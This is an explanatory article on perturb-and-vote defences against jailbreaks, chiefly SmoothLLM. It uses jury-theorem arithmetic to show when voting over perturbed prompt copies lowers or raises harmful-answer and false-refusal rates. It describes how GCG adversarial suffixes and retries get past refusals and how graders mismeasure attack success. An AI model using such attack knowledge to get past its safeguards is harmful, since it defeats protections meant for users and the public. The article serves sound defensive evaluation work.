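# When voting over perturbed prompts makes a model's refusals more reliable

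## How perturb-and-vote works, and two ways a refusal can fail

A large language model generates text in reply to a prompt. Its developers usually train it to refuse some prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions or help with fraud. These refusals are not fully reliable. People find wordings that get past them, and because most models pick their words partly at random, the same wording can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next.

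Perturb-and-vote is a family of defences against both problems. Each defence makes several altered copies of the incoming prompt, sends each copy to the model separately, labels every reply as a refusal or an answer, and uses a vote over the labels to decide what the user receives. These defences need no retraining and no access to the model's internals, so an operator can use them with a model available only over the internet.

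### Refusals, jailbreaks and graders

Where a refusal begins is partly a matter of convention. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale: a direct answer, a hedged or partial reply, a plain "can't", a refusal that cites policy, and a shutdown that turns away even safe neighbouring requests. A vote needs two labels, so someone has to split the scale, and the choice of split affects how consistent a model appears. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models and sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4%, less than half the original, when he counted it as refusal.

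A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse such requests. In one much-studied kind, the attacker adds an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that looks like noise, to the end of a plain harmful request. The GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) algorithm searches for these suffixes by trial and error, guided by the model's gradients. Other attacks reword the request in fluent language. Researchers usually measure all of these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful answer.

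The opposite error is the false refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that can look harmful because of the verb "kill". False refusals and harmful answers need to be measured separately. In an audit of 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032), while the share of harmless prompts that a model refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. A low attack success rate is therefore no evidence that a defence can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a defence that refused everything would score zero.

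A grader, which can be a model, a rule or a person, decides which replies count as harmful. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), early studies checked whether a reply opened with a stock refusal phrase. Later ones trained classifiers to spot harmful content or asked a second language model for a verdict, sometimes against a written rubric. The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged harmful requests, the success rate was 100% according to a refusal-phrase check, 50% according to a language model using a rubric, and 42% according to an informal reading by hand.

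A grader's errors feed into the attack success rate by a simple formula, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out. If a fraction α of replies is truly harmful, the grader will on average report

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that it catches and FPR the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right on 80% of replies from each. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one system, it reports 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, it reports 46%. The two systems are equally unsafe, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader. A defence that alters prompts also alters the style of the replies, so a comparison of "with vote" and "without vote" is open to exactly this distortion.

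### The SmoothLLM procedure

The best-known perturb-and-vote defence is SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). It has three settings: the number of copies of the prompt N, the percentage of characters to perturb q, and a margin for the vote γ. It processes each prompt in five steps.

1. It makes N copies and perturbs q% of the characters in each, choosing the positions afresh every time. A "swap" replaces scattered characters with random ones, an "insert" adds a random character after each chosen position, and a "patch" overwrites one unbroken run of characters.
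2. It sends each copy to the model and collects N replies.
3. A grader labels each reply 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else.
4. It works out the share of 1s and compares it with γ, which is normally one half. If the share is larger than γ, the harmful side wins; otherwise the other side does.
5. It picks one reply at random from the winning side and returns it to the user.

The attacked prompts in the Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters. With q at 10%, a swap redraws 16 of them in each copy. With ten copies and γ at one half, the defence returns a harmful answer only if at least six replies are harmful, since five out of ten does not exceed one half. The perturbation covers the whole prompt because the defence has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it is. GCG suffixes are brittle, and random edits usually break them while leaving the request legible.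 Robey and colleagues report GCG success rates below 1% with the defence on, and they derive a certificate, a proved bound on the defence's success, for suffixes that are brittle in a particular sense.

If the harmful side wins the vote, step 5 returns a reply that the defence's own grader has labelled harmful. For the GCG experiments, Robey and colleagues used a grader that checked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and gave the label 1 (harmful) to any reply that contained none of them. Nearly every reply to a harmless request therefore gets a 1, and step 5 correctly returns an answer. With this grader, the vote measures whether the model refuses most of the perturbed copies, rather than whether the request is harmful, and the defence follows the majority. An operator whose grader does recognise harmful content, such as a guard model (a separate classifier that checks prompts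 or replies against a safety policy), could block every flagged reply regardless of the vote.

Phrase lists also fail in a way specific to this defence. At q = 20%, one perturbed prompt was so garbled that Llama 2 replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The reply was harmless, but it contained none of the listed phrases, so the grader scored it as a jailbreak. With few copies, heavier perturbation sometimes raised the measured attack success rate, which Robey and colleagues blame on such replies.

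The idea of voting over noisy copies came from image recognition. Small changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier f give the wrong label. Randomized smoothing replaces f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds random noise to the image many times over and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x′) = c, where x′ is a noisy version of x.

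For image classifiers, perturb-and-vote comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can flip the label. Text is made of discrete characters, so for language models the noise has to be edits rather than slight shifts in pixel values. A language model also outputs free text rather than a label, so a grader must label each response. SmoothLLM therefore smooths the model and the grader together, and faults in either can affect the vote.

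The first version of *SmoothLLM*, from October 2023, described the method as the first algorithm designed to defend against jailbreaks. The abstract of the journal version (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) no longer includes that claim.

### Occasional and settled failures

Whether a vote helps on a harmful prompt x depends on one number, the per-prompt failure rate p(x), which is the probability that a randomly perturbed copy of x gets a harmful answer. This probability averages over both the random choice of characters to perturb and the model's random sampling of words. Robey and colleagues use its complement, α = 1 − p(x), and treat the N replies as N flips of a biased coin. This is accurate as long as the defence draws the copies independently, because then, for a fixed prompt with known p(x), whether one copy fails doesn't help predict whether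 another will.

Few prompts have a failure rate of exactly zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the failure rate for unaltered prompts, which amounts to p(x) with no perturbation. They tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single reply by always choosing its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

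Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, which matters for a defence that rewords every prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.0002 chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 0.45 chance with the worst paraphrase. Even if the other 24 paraphrases never failed, the average over all 25 would be 0.018, ninety times the original probability. So p(x) can be higher for the perturbed copies than for the prompt the user typed, and measuring it on unaltered prompts is a poor substitute for measuring it on the copies.

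Suppose a defence with ten copies and a margin of one half receives two harmful prompts. Prompt A gets a harmful answer on 1 copy in 10, and prompt B on 9 in 10.

Prompt A is an example of an occasional failure, because a single copy gets through one time in ten. With the vote, it gets through only if at least six of the ten copies fail, which almost never happens because typically only one does. Adding more copies makes this even rarer, because the share of harmful replies settles closer to one tenth, well below one half.

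Voting has the opposite effect on prompt B, which is a settled failure. With a single copy, the model refuses one time in ten. With the vote, nine harmful answers outvote the one refusal, so the user almost always gets what they asked for. Each extra copy makes the harmful outcome more certain.

More votes make failure rarer when each copy's chance of failing is below the voting threshold, and nearly certain when it is above. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Changing γ moves the threshold, so a prompt that fails on 6 copies in 10 is a settled failure under a simple majority but an occasional one under a rule that releases an answer only when 80% of the copies produce one. Harmless prompts behave the same way. If a model refuses the Python question on 7 copies in 10, a majority vote will refuse it nearly every time.

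Occasional failures are worth removing because attackers can retry. A prompt with failure rate p gets at least one harmful answer in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a failure rate of just 1% gives an attacker a 98% chance of success within 392 tries. Among the 454 pairs of prompt and model in Larsen's data that produced any compliance, the median expected number of tries an attacker would need was two. A vote makes each try on prompt A far less likely to succeed, but an attacker who has found prompt B doesn't need to retry.

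### What an average over prompts leaves out

Safety tests usually report one figure for a whole set of prompts, which doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 harmful prompts. The first fails on 10% of the copies of every prompt. The second fails on 90% of the copies of ten prompts and about 1% of the copies of the other ninety. Both have a single-copy failure rate of 10%. A majority vote over ten copies cuts the first model's failure rate to almost nothing, but the second model's stays at about 10%, with almost all of the failures on those same ten prompts.

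Real models show this kind of divergence. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 different sampling settings, with 49 replies per prompt at each setting. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% across most of the settings, but the spread over prompts changed a great deal. As the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is) rose, the chance of a harmful answer fell for many prompts and rose from practically zero for others. They did not perturb or vote, but their results imply that with the average fixed at 20%, the benefit of a vote could be large or nil depending on how the 20% is spread over prompts.

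Larsen's counts show roughly how much labels vary across runs in small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of prompts got the same label in all 20 runs, usually a refusal. But one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Some of this variation is noise from the grader, which gave mixed labels to word-for-word identical replies on 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts where Larsen could check. Twenty runs are also too few to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 1%.

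Voting makes a model's behaviour steadier, which can hide a failure as well as remove one. Larsen measures stability as the share of runs that agree with a prompt's most common label, and recommends voting for high-stakes decisions. Voting raises prompt B's stability from 0.9 to nearly 1, but it also raises the rate of harmful answers from 90% to nearly 100%. Without the vote, a tester who repeated prompt B a few dozen times would probably see some refusals and suspect a problem. The vote removes almost all of those refusals, so the model looks steady even though it is consistently wrong on that prompt.

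## Working out what a vote can gain when errors are shared

The gain from a vote on a set of harmful prompts is the single-copy failure rate minus the voted failure rate. Both can be computed from the failure rate p(x) on each prompt x. A binomial formula gives the probability that the vote fails on each prompt, and averaging these probabilities gives the voted failure rate for the set. The formula comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, and later work on jurors who make the same mistakes also applies to copies of a prompt.

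### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. An odd number N of jurors choose between two verdicts by majority vote. Each juror is right with the same probability c, and the jurors err independently. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(N, c) = Σ C(N, k) · c^k · (1 − c)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

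where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of N. If c is above one half, this probability rises as the jury grows and tends to 1. When each juror is right 80% of the time, a jury of three is right 89.6% of the time and a jury of nine 98.0%.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the theorem by adding two jurors at a time. Two newcomers can change the verdict only if the old jury split by a single vote. If it was wrong by one vote, two correct newcomers put it right. If it was right by one vote, two mistaken newcomers spoil it. With N = 2m + 1, the net change in the probability of a correct verdict is

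C(N, m) · [c(1 − c)]^(m + 1) · (2c − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative whenever c is below one half, meaning that jurors are wrong more often than right. Every added pair of jurors then makes the majority less accurate.

In perturb-and-vote, each copy acts as a juror. The correct verdict on a harmful prompt is a refusal, so a copy's chance of voting correctly is c = 1 − p(x). The grader supplies the two possible verdicts. Copies of a fixed prompt are equally competent because the defence draws them all in the same way. Human jurors differ in competence, but *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) cites a 1989 result by the statistician Philip Boland that large juries still approach certainty if their average competence stays above one half. Because the votes are assumed to be independent, the share of correct votes settles near c as the jury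 grows. This makes the majority more reliable only if the remaining assumption holds, that c exceeds one half. A settled failure violates that assumption, so enlarging the jury makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Jurors with a common influence

Real juries are the most obvious case in which the independence assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't make jurors independent, because even jurors who never speak to one another hear the same witnesses, share the same concepts and may sit in the same hot room. If one of these shared influences misleads one juror, it is likely to mislead the others.

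Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) modelled a common influence as an opinion leader who is right with the same probability c as everyone else. Each juror adopts the leader's view with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between any two votes is then π².

If c = 0.8 and π = 0.5, the correlation is 0.25. Each juror is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the leader is right, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 when the leader is wrong. A very large jury therefore agrees with the leader every time and is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single juror. If π is 0.3 instead, the correlation is 0.09, and each juror is right with probability 0.56 even when the leader is wrong. The majority of a large jury is then right whether or not the leader is, so its accuracy tends to 100%. The change happens where c(1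 − π) equals one half, which for c = 0.8 is at π = 0.375.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, treat the evidence itself as the common influence on jurors' votes. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each vote is an independent signal of whether the defendant is guilty, but jurors in a courtroom see only the same evidence, which may be misleading. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly but doesn't improve the evidence. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. If the standard of proof requires more certainty than that, no jury is large enough to meet it.

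In a perturb-and-vote defence, the prompt plays the role of the evidence, because every perturbed copy is made from it. The prompt is misleading when p(x) is above the voting threshold. Misleading evidence in court mostly comes from bad luck or a lying witness, while a jailbreak prompt is written in order to mislead.

### From one prompt to a set of prompts

Suppose a defence draws N copies of a harmful prompt x independently and decides by simple majority, with N odd to avoid ties. The vote fails with probability

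V_N(x) = Σ C(N, k) · p(x)^k · (1 − p(x))^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

Across a set of prompts, the single-copy failure rate is p̄, the mean of p(x), and the voted failure rate is the mean of V_N(x).

As N grows, V_N(x) tends to 1 on settled failures, where p(x) is above one half, and to 0 on occasional ones, where it is below. If p(x) is exactly one half, V_N(x) stays at one half. The voted failure rate is the mean of V_N(x) over harmful prompts, so it tends to the share of those prompts whose p(x) is above one half. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) proves the same limit for votes over repeated answers from one language model.

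The vote on a prompt x reaches its limit with fewer copies when p(x) is further from the threshold of ½. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a vote over N copies differs from that limit is at most exp(−2N(p(x) − ½)²), so a prompt half as far from the threshold needs four times as many copies for the same bound. The bound is loose. For p(x) = 0.2 and nine copies, it gives 20%, while the exact formula gives 2.0%.

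Correlation appears only once the prompt varies. Pick a prompt at random from the set and look at two of its copies. The probability that both fail is the mean of p(x)², so the covariance of the two votes is the mean of p(x)² minus p̄², which is the variance of p. Each vote on its own has variance p̄(1 − p̄). Dividing one by the other gives the error correlation:

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

The correlation is 0 when all prompts have the same failure rate, and 1 when every prompt fails either always or never. It cannot be negative, because a variance cannot be negative. Arrhenius and Markström note that negatively correlated jurors do better than independent ones, since when one juror is wrong, another tends to be right. A vote over independently drawn copies of a prompt cannot gain this benefit.

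Whether the votes are independent given x depends on how the defence is designed. If it paraphrases the prompt once and then makes N noisy versions of the paraphrase, one bad paraphrase can cause errors in all N votes. The formula then applies with the paraphrase in place of x. Showing the model its earlier replies also makes the votes dependent. A fixed system prompt or a habitual mistake by the grader can make p(x) high, but it doesn't affect independence, because it is the same for every call and is already part of p(x).

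### Three prompt sets with about the same single-copy failure rate

This example uses three sets of harmful prompts. In the uniform set, every prompt has p(x) = 0.2. In the all-or-nothing set, 20% of the prompts have p(x) = 1 and the rest have p(x) = 0. In the near-threshold set, 30% of the prompts have p(x) = 0.6 and the rest have p(x) = 0.03.

| | Uniform | All-or-nothing | Near-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
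| Failure rate, 1 copy | 20% | 20% | 20.1% |
| 3 copies | 10.4% | 20% | 19.6% |
| 9 copies | 2.0% | 20% | 22.0% |
| 25 copies | 0.04% | 20% | 25.4% |
| Limit as N grows | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

For the near-threshold set, the nine-copy figure comes from two binomial sums. The vote fails with probability 0.733 on a prompt with p(x) = 0.6, and about three times in a million on a prompt with p(x) = 0.03. The voted failure rate is 0.3 × 0.733, or 22.0%. The variance of p(x) is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.03)² = 0.068, and dividing it by 0.201 × 0.799 gives ρ = 0.42.

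Voting harms the near-threshold set, even though another set has more correlated errors. When errors are perfectly correlated, extra copies make no difference, since nine copies of a prompt that always fails do no worse than one. Voting can do harm only if there are prompts on which a single copy sometimes refuses but the majority doesn't. In the near-threshold set, single copies refuse 40% of the time on 30% of the prompts. Those refusals make up 12% of all single-copy results, and a large enough vote overrules all of them. It also removes the occasional failures on the other prompts, which make up 2.1% of results. The failure rate therefore goes from 20.1% with a single copy to a limit of 30%, a gain of 12 points minus 2.1.

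A common shortcut is to put the average failure rate into the binomial formula. With p̄ = 0.2 and nine copies, this predicts a voted failure rate of 2.0% for all three sets, which is right for the uniform set but wrong by a factor of ten or more for the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the underlying problem as a tension between independence and competence. Averaged over all cases, jurors may well be right more often than not, but their votes are correlated. Within a single case, with everything the jurors share held fixed, their votes are independent, but in some cases the jurors are more often wrong than right. The shortcut combines the average competence over all cases with the independence that holds only within a single case.

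The same split explains how votes can be both independent and correlated. In the near-threshold set, a copy of a randomly chosen prompt fails 20.1% of the time. If one copy has failed, the chance that another copy of the same prompt fails rises to 54%, because the first failure strongly suggests that the prompt has p(x) = 0.6. If p(x) is already known, the first failure doesn't change the chance of a second.

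The row for three copies could mislead a tester into expecting nine to do better. Voting over three copies lowers the near-threshold set's failure rate slightly, from 20.1% to 19.6%, but five copies raise it to 20.5%, which is worse than not voting. The first two extra copies remove almost all of the rare failures on the 3% prompts, while refusals on the 60% prompts decline slowly. Fortuna and Bertalanič credit Lingjiao Chen and colleagues with tracing this rise and later fall in accuracy to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

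A condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a tendency to competence rules out this kind of reversal for simple majorities. It requires jurors to be competent by any given margin at least as often as they are incompetent by that margin. For prompts, this means that a failure rate of 0.6 must be no more common than one of 0.4, a rate of 0.7 no more common than one of 0.3, and so on. The formula of Shteingart and colleagues shows why this is enough. The factor c(1 − c) is the same at 0.4 and 0.6, while 2c − 1 has the same size but opposite signs. The effects of an extra pair of copies on two such prompts therefore cancel, and any surplus of prompts with the lower failure rate produces a gain. The near-threshold set fails the condition because it has 30% of its prompts at 0.6 and none at 0.4.

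Shared errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence. On the uniform set, nine harmful answers out of nine would occur about once in two million votes. On the near-threshold set they occur about once in 330, and on the all-or-nothing set once in five. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that when a person consults several AI models, correlated errors make unanimous wrong answers more common than independence predicts, so people who assume independence trust unanimity too much. Likewise, a nine-to-nothing vote to answer is weak evidence that a prompt is safe if nobody has measured how the defence's errors cluster.

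### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have long had to deal with correlated observations, and Fortuna and Bertalanič borrow one of their tools, the design effect introduced by Leslie Kish. It converts N correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Across a set of prompts, the share of failing copies has variance p̄(1 − p̄)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. N_eff is the number of copies with independent errors that would give the same variance, and it never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N is. In the near-threshold set, nine copies are equivalent to 2.0 independent copies, and an unlimited number to 2.4. In the all-or-nothing set, any number of copies is equivalent to one.

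In the near-threshold set, nine copies amount to 2.0 effective votes but do worse than one copy. The effective number measures how much the share of failing copies varies from prompt to prompt, but the vote depends only on which side of the threshold that share falls on. The effective number can also understate the gain from voting. The jury with π = 0.3 has a correlation of 0.09, so it never amounts to more than about 11 effective votes. Eleven independent jurors would be right 98.8% of the time, but this jury's accuracy tends to 100% as jurors are added.

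Two prompt sets can even have the same p̄ and ρ, and therefore the same effective number at every N, but very different voted failure rates when N is large. Suppose that in the first set, five prompts in nine have p(x) = 0.36 and the others never fail. In the second, one prompt in six has p(x) = 0.6 and the others have p(x) = 0.12. Both sets have p̄ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2. With nine copies, their voted failure rates are close, at 10.5% and 12.4%. With more copies, the rate falls toward zero in the first set, where no prompt has p(x) above 0.36, and rises toward 16.7% in the second, because of the prompts at 0.6.

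Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, proves more generally that jurors' individual competence and pairwise correlation do not determine how reliable their majority is. For example, three jurors might each be right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. If they were independent, the majority would be right 84.4% of the time. Kaniovski calculates that with this correlation it could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how the errors overlap. At the low end, exactly two jurors are wrong 30% of the time, which is enough to lose the vote. At the high end, exactly one juror is wrong 45% of the time, which does not change the verdict, and all three are wrong together 10% of the time.

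The votes of a prompt's copies can be correlated in fewer ways than those of Kaniovski's jurors, because they must be independent once the prompt is fixed. With the same competence and correlation, a majority vote of three copies can be right between 78% and 84% of the time. But the range of possible results widens as N grows. For p̄ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.2, the limit of the voted failure rate can be anywhere from zero to just under 37.5%, depending on how many prompts have copies that fail more than half the time.

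### What can still be guaranteed from ρ

Even so, correlation supports some guarantees. In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha proved a lower bound on a majority's success that uses only average competence and pairwise correlations. Arrhenius and Markström restate it, and in the terms used here it says that if p̄ is below one half,

voted failure rate ≤ v / (v + (½ − p̄)²), where v = p̄(1 − p̄)/N_eff.

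The bound is loose. With nine copies, it allows a failure rate of up to 16% on the uniform set, where the true rate is 2.0%, and up to 47% on the near-threshold set, where the true rate is 22.0%. Arrhenius and Markström point out that the bound is loose because it ignores correlations among three or more voters.

Rearranging the bound gives a rule for when a vote is certain to help. The voted failure rate must be below the single-copy rate if

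N_eff > ((1 − p̄)/(½ − p̄))².

For a single-copy failure rate of 20%, this comes to 7.1 effective votes. Since N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, no number of copies reaches that level unless ρ is below 0.14. This limit on ρ is the square of 0.375, the point at which the opinion leader starts to determine the jury's majority. The two figures agree because the leader model is the bound's worst case at that point, where a mistaken leader gives every juror exactly a one-half chance of being wrong. With fewer than 7.1 effective votes, voting could help or hurt, depending on the distribution of p(x).

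Fortuna and Bertalanič derive a limit on how much a vote can change. On a prompt below the threshold, the most that a vote can do is remove all the failures, a change of p(x). On a prompt above it, the most it can do is remove all the refusals, a change of 1 − p(x). The smaller of these two numbers is never more than 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), and averaging over prompts gives

|voted failure rate − p̄| ≤ 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ).

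If p̄ is 20% and ρ is 0.9, a vote can move the failure rate by at most 3.2 points in either direction, so an operator would pay for nine calls and gain very little. If ρ is 0.42, the limit is about 18 points. An operator who knows only p̄ can still say that a majority vote will at most double the failure rate. Each prompt with a failure probability above one half contributes more than half a failure to the average, so the share of such prompts must be less than 2p̄.

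Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested the calculation on 13 open-weight models, using exam questions and not refusals. The questions came from five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and science, and each model answered each question up to 30 times, with no perturbation. From the spread of answers to each question, they predicted how accurate the vote would be at each vote size. Over 650 combinations of model, benchmark and vote size, the predictions were off by 0.48 percentage points on average. The error correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, and the predicted gain from an unlimited number of votes was only 0.4 to 1.2 points per benchmark. The close fit is good evidence that treating a model's repeated answers as independent given the question works in practice. The high correlations carry over less easily, because most of these models had to answer before reasoning. The two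 that reasoned first had a lower correlation (0.66 against 0.81) and gained more from voting, improving by 7.2 and 2.8 points from one answer to 30. For refusals, an operator has to estimate ρ from repeated copies of harmful prompts.

Lowering ρ does not necessarily make a vote more accurate. In a side experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0. ρ fell, but the vote became no more accurate because the extra variety went into different wrong answers. A refusal vote has only one wrong label, so its errors can't spread in that way, but ρ can still fall without improving the vote. If a new perturbation lowers p(x) from 0.95 to 0.6 on the worst prompts and leaves the others at zero, both ρ and the single-copy failure rate fall, but a large vote still fails on the same prompts.

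### Harmless prompts need their own calculation

The same arithmetic gives the voted false refusal rate if p(x) is replaced by r(x), the probability that the model refuses a randomly drawn copy of a harmless prompt x. If a model refuses 60% of the copies on 5% of harmless prompts and never refuses the rest, its false refusal rate with a single copy is 3%. Voting over nine copies raises the rate to 3.7%, and it approaches 5% as the number of copies grows.

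A vote can therefore help on harmful prompts and hurt on harmless ones, or the other way round. The jury theorem's competence condition can likewise apply to each state of the world separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that jurors must then be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A single p̄ and ρ for a mixed set of prompts would average over the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. An operator who measures the two sets separately gets a failure rate and a correlation for each, and can adjust the voting threshold to trade one failure rate off against the other.

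## Measuring how far the errors are shared

To work out how much voting will help, an operator needs to know how the failure rate p(x) varies across the prompts in a test set. One call per prompt is enough to estimate the average, p̄, but measuring the spread takes repeated calls on each prompt.

### Prompts, copies, replies and grades

Votes differ for four reasons. Some prompts are riskier than others, random edits turn one prompt into different copies, the model samples different replies to the same copy, and the grader may label the same reply differently each time. A tester can separate these effects by making several copies of every prompt, sampling a second reply to some copies, and grading some replies twice, so that each step is repeated with the earlier ones held fixed. Biroli (2026) used a nested design of this kind in *Escaping Alignment*, with 100 noisy versions of each harmful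 prompt and 300 replies to each version.

The correlation between two votes depends on how much they share. Two grades of the same reply share the most, so they agree most often. Two replies to the same perturbed copy share less, and votes from two copies of the same prompt share only the prompt. The formulas for the gain from voting use only this last correlation, ρ, because the defence uses a new copy, reply and grade for every vote.

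The other correlations show which changes to the defence could help. Suppose two replies to the same copy nearly always get the same label, while two copies of the same prompt often get different ones. The label then depends mainly on how the prompt was edited. An operator who saved effort by sampling three replies to each of three copies would get nine votes, but little more information than three votes would give.

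### Estimating ρ from the counts

Suppose a tester sends n copies of each prompt and counts the failures, k. The obvious estimate of p(x) is k/n. Its average over prompts is a good estimate of p̄, but it varies more across prompts than p(x) does, because sampling noise adds to the real differences between prompts. Dividing the variance of k/n by p̄(1 − p̄) therefore gives roughly ρ + (1 − ρ)/n instead of ρ. With three copies per prompt and a true correlation of 0.2, the result is about 0.47.

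Counting pairs of copies avoids the problem. A prompt with k failures among n copies has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of copies, and in k(k − 1) of them both copies failed. The share of such pairs is an unbiased estimate of p(x)². If M is the average of this share over all prompts, then

ρ ≈ (M − p̄²) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

In this invented example, a tester sends ten copies of each of 20 harmful prompts:

| Failing copies out of 10 | Number of prompts | Share of pairs in which both fail | Share of three-copy votes that fail |
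|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the 20 prompts | | 0.124 | 0.170 |

Of the 200 copies, 36 fail, so p̄ is 0.18. The correlation is (0.124 − 0.032) / 0.148, or 0.62. Using the raw spread of k/n would have given 0.66.

The last column estimates the voted failure rate without using ρ. Any three of the ten copies form a three-copy vote. For a prompt with six failures, 80 of the 120 possible trios contain at least two failing copies, so the vote fails two times in three. The three-copy failure rate averaged over all prompts is 17.0%, compared with 18.0% for a single copy. The same calculation gives 17.4% for five copies and 20.0% for nine. The method needs no assumption about the shape of p(x), but it can't estimate the failure rate for votes with more copies than the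 tester drew.

These estimates are less certain than they would be with 200 independent calls. By the design-effect formula, ten copies of a prompt with ρ = 0.62 give about as much information about p̄ as 1.5 independent calls, so the whole test is equivalent to about 30. The standard error of p̄ is therefore 7 percentage points. Doubling the number of copies would raise the effective total only from 30 to 31, while doubling the number of prompts would double it. A tester who wants an interval around any of these figures should resample whole prompts with all their copies, because resampling individual calls would treat them as independent.

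Extra copies help determine which side of the voting threshold a prompt is on. A prompt with p(x) = 0.6 is a settled failure under a simple majority, but it has a 24% chance of showing ten or fewer failures in a test of 20 copies. With 50 copies, it has a 10% chance of showing 25 or fewer. It is therefore sensible to test a moderate number of copies of many prompts first, then test more copies of the prompts whose counts are near the threshold.

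### Fitting a curve to the failure rates

To extrapolate to larger votes, a tester has to assume a shape for p(x). The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and can pile up prompts near zero, near one or at both ends. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its error correlation takes a simple form:

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1).

If p(x) follows a beta distribution, the count of failures for each prompt follows a beta-binomial distribution. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose the beta parameters a and b that make the observed counts most likely. They warn against fitting the curve to the raw proportions k/n because that treats each proportion as exact. Their method also allows the number of tries to vary by prompt, which is necessary when uncertain prompts are given more tries.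 In simulations with 159 prompts, ten tries per prompt gave much better estimates than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000.

In their jailbreak experiments, a was commonly below 1 and b below 2. Those values imply a correlation above 0.25, so any number of tries would be worth fewer than four independent ones. At a single-copy failure rate of 20%, voting is guaranteed to help only if the copies are worth at least 7.1 independent ones. The comparison is only rough, because each of their tries could use a newly written attack on the same harmful request, whereas a defence votes over copies of one prompt it has already received.

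A beta curve can also give the wrong sign for the gain. The beta distribution with the mean and correlation of the worked example has a = 0.11 and b = 0.49. It puts 16.5% of prompts above a failure probability of one half, so it predicts that a very large vote would lower the failure rate from 18% to 16.5%. In the counts, however, four of the 20 prompts failed on more than half of their copies, which suggests that the rate would rise to 20%. Twenty prompts are too few to decide between the two predictions, but the example shows that the sign of the predicted gain can depend on the assumed shape.

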